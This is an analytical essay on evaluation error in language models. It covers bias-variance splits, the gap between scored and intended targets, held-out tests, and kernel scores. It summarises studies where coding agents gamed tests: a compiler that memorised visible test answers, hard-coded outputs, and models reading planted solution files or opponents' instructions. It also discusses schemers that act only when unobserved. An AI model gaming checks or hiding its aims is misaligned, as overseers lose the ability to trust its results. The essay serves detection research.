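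Johnston argues that a highly capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it, and so would do the same thing each time. If powerful models mostly fail inconsistently, that might be some evidence against such a system. Another commenter replies that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move a third of the time, so its moves vary as much as possible while it pursues a single goal.

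RobertM also complains that the paper ignores deceptive schemers, AI systems that hide their real aims. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer would consistently achieve an outcome other than the intended one, so it would show up as bias. This is true only if the schemer acts on its aim during the test. Suppose a model makes random errors in 1% of its runs on yes-or-no questions, and would pursue a secret aim only when it was sure nobody was checking it. Its measured variance share would be 99%, the same as for a model that makes the same errors without a secret aim.

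A high variance share could also hide an agent that pursues a harmful goal with great determination in every run, but a different goal from run to run. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this would still be much better than a model with a single wrong goal, because the bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent over time or between copies of the model. That is plausible for plans that need many copies to cooperate for months, but less reassuring if one run can do serious damage.

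The most relevant newer evidence comes from Graham and colleagues, who put 175 questions to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model every question 20 times. Some questions were about AI safety, such as what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another.

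The team chose clear questions with high stakes or an obvious good answer, because a consistent model can still vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. This consistency doesn't show that the models' aims are good, or that the models would act in line with their answers.

The team also tested models trained to misbehave in narrow ways, and these contradicted themselves much more. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible identities over 20 runs when asked to describe itself. Training a model to misbehave evidently doesn't always give it a stable goal. But this model's score on a school mathematics test also fell by 16 percentage points, so the training may have damaged it more generally.

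Researchers also disagree about whether trends in today's models can predict the behaviour of much more capable ones. Sohl-Dickstein points out that trends in a model's loss have often continued from toy systems to large models, and he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. But those trends are in total loss, which falls fairly smoothly as models grow. The variance share on hard questions rises in some model families and not in others, so it shows no clear trend to extend.

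The paper's theoretical argument doesn't settle the dispute either. Hägele and colleagues argue that almost none of the possible systems that evolve step by step would act as optimisers of a fixed goal, so turning a language model into one should take considerable effort. RobertM responds that almost none of them would write grammatical English either, yet training reliably produces models that do. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison and says every useful property takes work to train. But AI companies are already working hard to train models to complete long tasks, and the argument doesn't show whether those models will learn the right goals first.

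The team also concludes that research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score it, has become relatively more important. They reason that if models rarely pursue goals nobody trained for, more of the remaining danger comes from training them on the wrong goal. The experiments don't test this directly, because the team chose tasks where they believed the score matched what people wanted.

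## Measuring the gap between the scored target and the intended one

When a score doesn't match what people wanted, a model can fail in two ways at once. It can miss the target that its training rewarded, and that target can be in the wrong place. Hägele and colleagues propose dividing bias accordingly:

bias = (average output − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

They worry that a badly specified objective would account for most of the error in very capable models, because such models would meet their training objective with little bias or variance. An evaluator can add up error in the same way, replacing the training objective with the scored target, meaning the answer key, tests or rubric that produces the score.

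### Why the two parts can't be squared separately

Here are two made-up cases. In both, the model's average output is 1 above the scored target.

| Intended target | Scored target | Average output | Model's deviation | Scored target's deviation | Total bias | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The deviations are added before squaring, so the squared bias in the top row is (1 + 2)² = 9. Squaring them separately gives 1 + 4 = 5. The other 4 is a cross term, 2 × 1 × 2, which is positive because both deviations are in the same direction. This term makes it misleading to assign each fault a percentage of the error. Correcting the model alone would cut the squared bias from 9 to 4, a reduction of 5. Correcting the target alone, with the model still 1 above it, would cut it from 9 to 1, a reduction of 8. The two reductions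 add up to 13, more than the original error.

In the bottom row the two faults mostly cancel, so the squared bias against the intended target is only 1 and doesn't reveal either fault. If further training brought the average output to exactly 8, the squared bias would be zero against the scored target but would rise from 1 to 4 against the intended one.

An evaluator who has only the scored target finds a squared bias of 1 in both rows. If the variance is also 1, the evaluator reports that variance makes up 50% of the error. Against the intended target, variance makes up 10% of the error in the top row.

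*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between the reward a model receives and what its developers want. The survey describes the developers' true objective as unobserved, so measuring the gap requires a second, better approximation of that objective.

### Scoring the same work twice

The usual method is to score the same piece of work twice, once on checks the system could use while working and once on held-out tests, and then take the difference.

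*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs from scratch. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines of code, for a program that reads the common data format JSON, to about 110,000, for the core of an operating system. Each task has a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

The visible tests check one feature at a time. For a database, separate tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might do all three in one query. The specification says that people will use the features together, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, and that a program that meets the specification should pass both sets.

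They made about 2,000 runs with three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and the open-source OpenCode, which ran several other companies' models. Nearly all the models scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's visible and held-out scores differed by roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three strategies for deciding which draft to improve next. Models with higher scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

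Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The gap shrinks as models become more capable, but this doesn't by itself show that they are less prone to taking shortcuts. When a model passes nearly every visible test, its gap is almost the same as its failure rate on the held-out tests. A model that passes 98% of visible tests and 60% of held-out ones has a gap of 38 points and a held-out failure rate of 40%. Better programming ability lowers that failure rate, so it would shrink the gap even if models were just as prone to taking shortcuts.

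The result also doesn't contradict the worry about badly specified objectives. The models had almost no error left on the visible tests, so nearly all their remaining failures were in behaviour those tests didn't cover. The trend was different in older experiments. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises 2022 work by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more effectively and true performance dropped sharply past a certain level of capability.

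### What a gap can mean

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but they rarely found deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. In the clearest case, a supposed compiler had stored the expected results of the visible tests, and it scored 97% on those and 0% on the held-out ones. An earlier draft from the same run was a genuine compiler that scored 53% and 43%. The search strategy chose the fake because it selected drafts by their scores on the visible tests.

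Far more often, features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its parts couldn't share information about the tables. The team doesn't consider this deliberate. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the gap, which measures differences in test outcomes, and direct observation of cheating.

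To find out whether agents lacked feedback or skill, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so a lack of feedback had been the main problem there. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

Some of the agents' compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests. A report should therefore give both scores as well as the gap.

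The gap also doesn't separate bias from variance. Suppose an agent always passes the visible tests and passes half of the held-out ones. If the same half fails in every run, the held-out error of 0.5 is all squared bias. If each test fails in a random half of the runs, the error is 0.25 squared bias plus 0.25 variance. The gap is 50 points in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated runs.

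*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks with an optional shortcut that raised the visible score but not the held-out one. Two model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The same agent took the shortcut in some runs but not others, even on tasks with an identical structure.

Their results also show why a small gap is weak evidence. On the task scored by accuracy, 69% of the runs that the judges considered honest did slightly worse on held-out data. The median gap was 0.5 percentage points for those runs and 25 for the flagged ones. However, the judges had seen the held-out scores, which explains some of the agreement between their verdicts and the size of the gap.

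The held-out check can also be a different kind of measurement from the visible one. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with *SpecBench*, agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the program, and the held-out score was the speed of training a whole AI model with it. In 73.8% of cases the visible score improved but the held-out one did not. The study counts all of these as reward hacking, which seems too broad. If the program takes up 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1% of that time, and small side effects could cancel the gain.

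### How well different checks detect shortcuts

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared held-out tests with two other detectors in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark first released in November 2025. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with visible tests that the agents could edit, and held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten. The other two detectors were model judges that read the finished programs and an automatic check that recorded any change to the test files. A person then reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

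The main comparison covers Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In total, 14 of their solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test:

| What the reviewers found | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Clear reward hacking | 7 |
| A heuristic that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 |
| An honest attempt that was too slow or missed an unusual case | 4 |

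So four of the 14 alarms were false. Each of the four honest solutions failed just one held-out test, which suggests that the number of failures could help a reviewer decide which alarms to check first.

Comparing visible and held-out test scores also missed many cases. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted about 30 heuristic solutions to the 145 problems whose tests were sound. About 24 failed the visible tests, so the comparison didn't flag them. Three passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. The other three passed both sets because the test cases didn't include the situations where their heuristics failed.

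The remaining nine problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine and on one of the 145 sound problems. Hard-coding was sometimes almost the only way to pass such strict tests. Each of the three agents had one clear case of reward hacking on the faulty problems that passed both the visible and the held-out tests.

The file check worked as intended, but all six alarms it raised were for correct solutions submitted by Gemini. In five of these cases, Gemini had deleted the test program after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up.

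Model judges did best. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. On the faulty ones, it had two false alarms and two misses, though most were debatable. It missed 2 of the 12 confirmed cases in the Codex and Claude solutions, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. The reviewers also didn't check every unflagged solution, so all the methods may have missed some shortcuts.

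Contest solutions are short, which makes them easier to judge than long projects. In *RH-Detect* (2026), the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use records than on other material. Still, reading the whole record can reveal failed attempts at an exploit, including abandoned ones that might not affect the test scores. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) uses a judge to give each run a suspicion score, from about 0.3 for the first move towards an exploit to 0.85 or more when the final program contains a deliberate bypass.

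### Planting shortcuts and counting their use

If researchers plant a shortcut in a task, software can record when a model uses it, without anyone having to judge. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in 21 text games, including Wordle and Battleship. Each of the 12 models they tested played each game in five sequences of three rounds. The rates below are the share of sequences in which a model used the shortcut at least once.

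| Planted shortcut | Average rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, in a file | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| The opponent's private instructions, readable | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A way to add to the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

The average over all four was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But a model's rate on one shortcut poorly predicted its rate on another. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sequences but looked up the answer in only 10%.

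In separate experiments with five of the models, most used the shortcuts more often as the games got harder. This complicates any claim that better models cheat less, because a fixed set of tasks gets easier for models as they improve. Gabor and colleagues found less reward hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models, but they warn that it may have moved to harder tasks.

The counts are exact, but they depend on the designers' view of what is forbidden. The instructions required models to follow the rules of the game but didn't specify which files they could read. A model might open a file out of curiosity, and a weak one might trigger a bug by accident. In Wordle, models that had used the answer file once almost always used it again, so accidents can't explain most of those cases, though the models may have thought that using the file was allowed.

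Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 realistic computing tasks and newer models. They planted the reference solution and the tests in a folder, with a note describing its contents. With no warning in the task, GPT-5.6-Sol opened the planted files on 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%. With the same instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%.

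In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. The software counted this as a violation like any other, but a user who read the report could have asked for a new attempt.

The team describes its rates as a lower bound, because the software detects only the planted shortcuts. It also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. They cheated on at most 2% of problems in EvilGenie and on 78% to 100% in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and can only be passed by cheating. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted shortcuts and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A model's "reward hacking rate" therefore means little without a description of the opportunities the model had to cheat.

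### When the intended target is a later outcome

Sometimes the intended target is an effect that appears months later, and people use an earlier judgement in its place. Hardy and Kim (2026) studied this in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, using transcripts of mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds in the United States. They asked 16 language models to rate the lessons on seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes.

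They compared these ratings with two targets: the ratings of trained experts who had watched videos of the same lessons, and value added, an estimate of how much more a teacher's pupils learned over the year than would be expected of pupils with similar earlier results. Expert ratings are the more convenient target, but schools want pupils to learn.

Models that agreed more closely with the experts did not agree more closely with pupils' gains, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to those gains. The models also agreed with each other more than with the experts. Combining their ratings often made the match with pupils' gains worse, even when Hardy and Kim counted only the cases where three models all agreed. Combining answers can't remove an error they share, whether the answers come from different models or from repeated runs of one model.

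Hardy and Kim then put the ratings and the gains on a common scale and squared the difference between them. They estimated how much of the variation in this squared error came from each part of the experiment:

| Source of variation | Median share |
|---|---|
| Item (the aspect of teaching) | 8% |
| Model | 7% |
| Prompt | 2% |
| Transcript | 2% |
| Combinations of two of these | 10% |
| Model, item and transcript together | 19% |
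| Model, prompt and transcript together | 14% |
| Other combinations of three | 5% |
| All four together, plus unexplained variation | 24% |

The figures for "combinations of two" and "other combinations of three" are sums of several medians, and medians needn't add up to 100%. Some estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 1% to 62% for the item and 0% to 58% for the prompt. Hardy and Kim conclude that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15%. The large shares for combinations mean that a model might do well on one transcript and badly on another, with no model or prompt reliably better overall.

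These are shares of the variation in squared error, not the error itself. If every model missed by 2 on every transcript, whatever the prompt, the squared error would always be 4, so there would be no variation to divide even though all the models were wrong. A small share for the model therefore means that switching among these 16 would make little difference, but they could still have a large error in common. Hardy and Kim also tracked whether each rating was too high or too low, and found that models often erred in the same direction on the same item and transcript.

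Part of the error is also noise. Value added describes a teacher's whole year, while the models rated a segment of one lesson, so even a perfect judge of that segment couldn't predict the year's results exactly. A low match with pupils' gains is therefore fair evidence against a model only when compared with how well other predictors do. The predictors Hardy and Kim use for comparison include the expert ratings and the teacher's experience.

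### What held-out tests leave out

Held-out tests are also a scored target, so they measure the gap only for the intended behaviour they cover. Suppose users need a program to do 100 things. The visible tests check 40 of them, the held-out tests check another 40, and no test checks the last 20. A program that passes all 40 visible tests and 30 of the held-out ones scores 100% and 75%, a gap of 25 points. Because the last 20 things are untested, it may do anywhere from 70 to 90 of the 100 correctly.

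The untested part of a target may look nothing like the tested part. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs, but on *SpecBench* it scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined several features. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the standard collection did not test for. If *SpecBench* had also left out invalid programs, it would have measured almost no gap for the same compiler.

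Writing more tests from the same specification may not reveal the gap. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that a check against written requirements can accept work that exploits something the requirements omit, even if the agent isn't trying to evade the check. Held-out tests also become less useful if developers keep using the scores to choose between versions, because the system is then selected partly for scoring well on those tests.

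One remedy is to have the people who set the task inspect a random sample of the work that passed both sets of tests. The share they reject estimates what the tests still miss. That share can be large, as METR found with AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

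## Tasks with many acceptable answers

In an open-ended task, such as naming a café, the target is a set of acceptable answers, so the usual split of error into bias and variance can show error where there is none.

### Why the usual split fails

Suppose the acceptable answers are −1 and +1, and a model gives each in half of its runs. If the loss is the squared distance to the nearest acceptable answer, the error is 0. But the mean answer is 0, which is 1 away from either acceptable answer, so the squared bias is 1. Every answer is also 1 away from the mean, so the variance is 1. The squared bias and variance therefore add up to 2, even though the error is 0.

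The formula fails because the target now depends on the output, so the cross term, 2(t − m)(m − y), no longer averages zero. Here t always equals the output, which is either −1 or +1, so the cross term is always −2 and cancels the bias and the variance. The formula would hold if +1 were the only correct answer, but the model would then be wrong half the time, with an average error of 2.

Averaging several acceptable answers can also produce an unacceptable one. A walker can go round a pond on the left or on the right, but the average of the two routes goes through the water. Averaging is safe when everything between two acceptable answers is also acceptable, as with a delivery due at any time from 2 to 4 o'clock. Even then, variance isn't the same as error, since a courier who comes at 2 on half the days and at 4 on the others is always on time, though the arrival times have a variance of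 1 hour squared.

The simplest remedy is to record only whether each answer is acceptable and use the formulas for pass/fail tests. The model in the example passes every time, so its error, bias and variance are all zero. However, someone has to judge every answer, and the record no longer shows which answer the model gave, so a model that suggests the same good café name to everyone gets the same result as one that suggests a thousand different good ones.

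### Treating the target as a distribution

Another approach is to compare the model's whole range of answers with a reference range, such as the answers that many people gave to the same request. Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, do this with kernel scores. A kernel is a rule that assigns a similarity to any two outputs. The simplest kernel assigns 1 if they are identical and 0 if they aren't. For one reference answer,

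kernel score = average similarity between two of the model's answers − 2 × average similarity between the model's answers and the reference

Lower scores are better. The score improves when a model's answers resemble the reference and worsens when they resemble one another. Averaged over many reference answers, the score is lowest for a model whose answers have the same distribution as the references. With the identical-or-not kernel, adding 1 to the score gives the Brier score of the model's distribution, and the figures below include that 1.

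Suppose half of the reference answers are A and half are B. One model gives A and B equally often, and another always gives A. If we score single answers by squared error, each scores 0 when it matches the reference and 2 when it doesn't. Both models match half the time, so both average 1.0.

The kernel score distinguishes the two models. Each model's answers match a reference half the time. Two answers from the mixed model also match each other half the time, so its score is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Two answers from the model that always gives A always match each other, so its score is 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.0.

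Gruber and Buettner prove that the expected kernel score splits cleanly:

expected score = noise + squared bias + variance

Noise comes from disagreement among the reference answers. Squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average distribution and the reference distribution. Variance is how far the model's individual distributions scatter around their average. A third model, which always gives A with one wording of the prompt and always gives B with another, shows what this variance includes:

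| Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Kernel score | Score for single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A and half B, with either wording | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A with one wording, B with the other | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

"Variance" has a narrower meaning here than in earlier sections. Each prediction is a whole distribution of answers, so variance arises only when that distribution changes, for example when someone rewords the prompt or retrains the model. The spread of answers within one distribution no longer counts as error.

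A model whose outputs vary too little therefore has high bias as well as low variance. Gruber and Buettner saw this when they trained image generators on handwritten digits and cut the zeros to about 1% of the training images. After a few passes through the data, the error on zeros began to rise. The increase came entirely from bias, as variance kept falling.

### Estimating the variance from samples

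Samples of a model's answers are enough to estimate these terms, so the method also works for models whose probabilities are secret. The measurer groups the answers so that each group comes from one distribution, such as one wording of the prompt. The estimate is then

variance = average similarity within groups − average similarity between groups

where the within-group average leaves out the comparison of each answer with itself. Suppose one wording gives A, A, A, B and another gives A, B, B, B. In each group, three of the six pairs match, so the average similarity within groups is 0.5. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each group, six match, which gives 0.375. The estimated variance is 0.125.

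For named options, this is the between-prompt variance, B, from the earlier procedure for runs that share a prompt. The within-prompt variance, W, is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the kernel score does not count it as error.

Gruber and Buettner recommend at least 10 groups, with at least as many answers in each group as there are groups, which means at least 100 runs per question. As with prompts, adding answers to each group can't make up for having too few groups. With small samples, the estimate can be negative.

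The measurer can estimate the noise from how often two reference answers to the same question disagree, as with raters. Subtracting the noise and the variance from the score gives the squared bias. One reference answer per question is enough to rank models because, as Gruber explains, removing the noise subtracts the same constant, which depends on the target, from every model's score.

### When always giving one answer is a fault

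In the example, the model that always answers A scores 0.5 worse than the mixed model, even though A is acceptable. Whether the lack of variety is a fault depends on how people use the answers. A visitor who asks once for a restaurant loses nothing if other visitors get the same recommendation, but someone who asks for ten café names and gets one name ten times has a useless list. Variety can also be unwanted even if every version is acceptable, as when a company wants its chatbot to explain the refund policy the same way to every customer.

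The reference answers may also include bad ones. Suppose people answer A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%, and C is unacceptable. A model that always answers A has a squared bias of 0.55² + 0.45² + 0.1² = 0.515. A model that answers A 30% of the time, B 30% and C 40% has a squared bias of 0.135, so it scores better even though 40% of its answers are unacceptable. It is safer to report the share of acceptable answers separately and compare distributions only among the acceptable answers.

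In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) compared models' answers with people's using exact matches. Parikh gave 105 language models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and asked for one-word answers, running each prompt eight times on most models. Oak made up 95% of the trees. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total.

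For 20 categories, Parikh also compared the models' answers with the first answers that people gave in an older survey. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of the people's. The comparison is rough, because the survey asked people to list as many examples as they could.

Oak was the first answer for 31% of people. With human answers as the reference, oak alone adds (0.95 − 0.31)² = 0.41 to the models' squared bias. The United States adds about as much, 0.43, because 66% of people named it when asked for a country, but only 2 of 820 model answers did. The people surveyed were American students, so most of them were naming their own country. Few users would want a chatbot to copy that habit, so a large distance from human answers isn't always a fault.

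Variety within one model is different from variety across models. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs, which was an unusual choice among the models. Asking several models might therefore give variety that asking Claude Fable 5 repeatedly would not.

Asking for an unusual answer helped only partly. In an earlier round with 44 models, asking for an unusual fruit instead of any fruit raised the number of different answers from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian.

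### Comparing longer texts

Two essays are almost never identical, so longer texts need a kernel that recognises partial similarity. The usual method converts each text into an embedding, a vector based on the text's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Hägele and colleagues measured the variance of answer embeddings for the safety questions without answer options, embedding only the final answers and not the reasoning. With few exceptions, the variance was higher on questions that made the models reason longer.

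For vectors of length 1, this variance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between two answers, apart from a small correction for the limited number of runs. It therefore measures the spread of answers to a single prompt, which a kernel score doesn't count as error. A higher value could mean that the models contradicted themselves more often, gave a wider range of acceptable answers or varied their wording more. Since bias is undefined on these questions, the experiment can't show whether the answers got worse.

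Gruber and Buettner tested whether this kind of spread predicts error. They measured it with kernel entropy, the negative of the average similarity between a model's own answers, which rises as the answers become more varied. For generated images, kernel entropy had a correlation of about 0.95 with the kernel score, so more varied outputs tended to have larger errors. For generated speech, the correlation was strongly negative, because the model's outputs were too similar to one another on the sentences it reproduced badly. Some correlation is expected because the kernel score includes the similarity between a model's own answers.

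They also tested kernel entropy with OPT models, which date from 2022, on two sets of questions with known answers, CoQA and TriviaQA. It was a better predictor of which answers were correct than the alternatives in almost every comparison. Spread is a useful warning on these questions because each has essentially one right answer, so varied answers can't all be correct. The same spread in a set of poems would not indicate a problem.

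### Opposite answers with similar embeddings

Embeddings capture topic and wording as well as meaning, so two contradictory answers can have similar embeddings. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave the two equal similarities.

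In a larger set of sentences, the negation was closer than a roughly similar sentence about 52% of the time. The models did better with very close paraphrases, which were closer than the negation 77% of the time.

Other work has also found that similarity scores can be high for sentences with opposite meanings. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with the words "very well" added, but 0.98 to its negation. *ArguAgent* (2026), which describes a tool for classroom discussions, reports high similarity between "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape". A language model that read the pupils' answers distinguished such opposites more reliably.

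In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) built a harder test from opinions people had written in online consultations. For each opinion, they generated one text with nearly the same words but the opposite view, and another with the same view in different words. Four embedding models placed the text with the same view closer to the original in 6% to 48% of 875 cases, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing.

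In one of these cases, the original opinion had a similarity of 0.87 to the opposite opinion and 0.82 to a paraphrase of itself. Suppose a model gives the original opinion in half of its runs and the opposite in the other half. Its embedding variance is 1 − (1 + 0.87)/2 = 0.065. A second model gives the original wording in half of its runs and the paraphrase in the other half. Its variance is higher, at 1 − (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.09, even though it never contradicts itself.

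Retraining can reduce the problem. After Blair and colleagues trained an embedding model on similar cases, the similarities in this example changed to 0.79 for the opposite view and 0.81 for the same view. They got a much wider gap, −0.74 for the opposite view and 0.99 for the same view, when they used people's votes on the topic to find the directions in the embedding that reflect disagreement and discarded the rest. This second method requires votes on each topic, which most evaluations don't have.

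Another option is to sort the answers into groups by meaning, as Graham and colleagues did with a language model, and then apply the identical-or-not kernel to the group labels. All the formulas above still hold if each answer belongs to exactly one group. Marking pairs of answers as compatible or incompatible isn't a safe substitute, because a vague answer may be compatible with both "yes" and "no". If the references were half "yes" and half "no" and the model always gave the vague answer, the squared bias would be −0.5.

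### Whether the range of answers fits the request

A model can give too few different answers to a creative request and too many to a factual question. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) study both problems together in *Generation Space Size*. A model's generation space is the set of meaningfully different answers it might give to a prompt, and ideally this is as large as the set of correct answers.

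The acceptable answers to "Write an email" can't be counted, but there are clearly more of them than for "Write an email to Dan". The team's benchmark, GSSBench, contains 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt allows more answers than the other. The team ran five small models on these prompts and checked whether various measures of spread were higher for the prompt that allowed more answers.

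The best measures were two versions of EigenScore, which converts ten answers into vectors and calculates roughly how large a volume they fill. They ordered the pairs correctly 59% to 75% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The smallest of three Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better than the largest, with 8 billion, on seven of the eight measures.

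These results are hard to interpret, because a low figure could mean either that the measure is poor or that the model's range doesn't fit the prompts. Yu and colleagues used the figures to choose the best measure, assuming that the models' ranges were about right. They also used the same figures to compare the models, assuming that the measure was accurate. Checking either assumption would require a separate test, such as having people sort a sample of the answers by meaning.

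Generation space size also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. The team points out that a model giving the same wrong answer to a factual question every time has a generation space of exactly the right size.

Spread among a model's answers can still help identify unspecified tasks. The team tested five models on 1,740 requests, some too ambiguous to answer well without asking the user a question. In all five models, one version of EigenScore was higher on average for the ambiguous requests. If a model's answers vary more than expected, the request may have been unclear, which is worth checking before treating the variation as a fault in the model.

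### How similar open-ended answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models' answers vary far too little. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Pairs of answers to different requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

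Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to one request share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. They reanalysed the original answers and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how the team identified different ideas.

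In one of the original experiments, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times as many. So some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Jiang and colleagues now describe that comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Sorting the answers by content gives a more specific result. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors for time formed two visible groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, and there were 35 other comparisons, most of them rare. (Some answers offered several metaphors.)

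People may choose the river just as often, since it is a very old metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but didn't use them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

They also tested whether a different prompt would produce more variety. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled the effective number of directions in which the embeddings varied, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The prompt may have changed the wording much more than the ideas.

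## Scoring by human and model judges

People can often recognise a good essay, plan or piece of medical advice without being able to write a program that checks for one. In these cases, a person or a model has to score each output. These judges make mistakes, which change both the measured bias and the measured variance.

### Rating against a rubric

In a rubric rating, the judge scores each output separately on each criterion. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* to rate eight models' answers to 620 questions from practising US doctors. Judges gave each answer 0 to 5 points each for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, for a total of up to 25.

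The average rating estimates how good the outputs are on the judge's scale, and the scale's top mark can serve as the target. Claude Opus 5 averaged 23.11 points out of 25, 1.89 short of full marks. Qwen 3.8 27B, the lowest-rated model, averaged 16.41, 8.59 short.

These distances depend on how the judge uses the scale. One judge's 4 may be another's 3, and the step from 4 to 5 may require a much bigger improvement than the step from 2 to 3. Full marks may also be the wrong target. If 20 points would satisfy the user, it makes more sense to record whether each answer reaches 20 and use the formulas for pass/fail tests.

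### Comparing outputs in pairs

Judges often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to give each one a mark. Pairwise comparisons estimate how often a judge prefers one system's output to another's. The Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952, combines many such comparisons into a single ranking. It gives each system a positive number, its strength, such that

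probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

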